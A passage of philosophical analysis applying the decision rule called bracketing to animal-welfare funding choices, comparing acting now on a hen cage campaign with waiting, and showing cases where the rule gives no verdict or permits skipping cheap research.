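Bracketing can compare waiting with the cage campaign if we consider only the next 20 years. Suppose the fund would do 2.65 units of good for hens at the end of that time, provided its trustees still want to and the opportunity still exists. Waiting is better in total if the chance that both conditions hold exceeds 38 per cent. If that chance could be anything from 25 to 70 per cent, the fund is worth between 0.66 and 1.86 units, compared with 1 for acting now. In that case, acting is better for today's hens, waiting is better for later hens, and bracketing gives no verdict.

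The case for waiting also depends on what we could learn. Within 20 years, researchers could measure whether a cage ban makes people eat more fish, which might settle whether the cage campaign does good in the near term, but they could not observe the effects a moral code will have in 2600. DiGiovanni considers research of little value when very hard-to-discover facts determine whether an intervention does more good than harm, and he recommends choosing interventions whose benefits do not depend on such facts.

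Bracketing can fail to recommend research that would do very little harm. Suppose a study would make people now worse off by 0.1 units and might show that the legacy campaign would do 100 units of good, in which case we would run the campaign. The chance of such a finding lies between 0 and 20 per cent, because some reasonable probability functions give the study no chance of settling anything. The study's total expected value is therefore between −0.1 and 19.9 units. Because people now would be slightly worse off and people in the far future might be much better off, the maximal bracket-sets disagree, and the rule permits skipping the study. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not recommend gathering information even when this seems required, and they think another version might handle such cases better.
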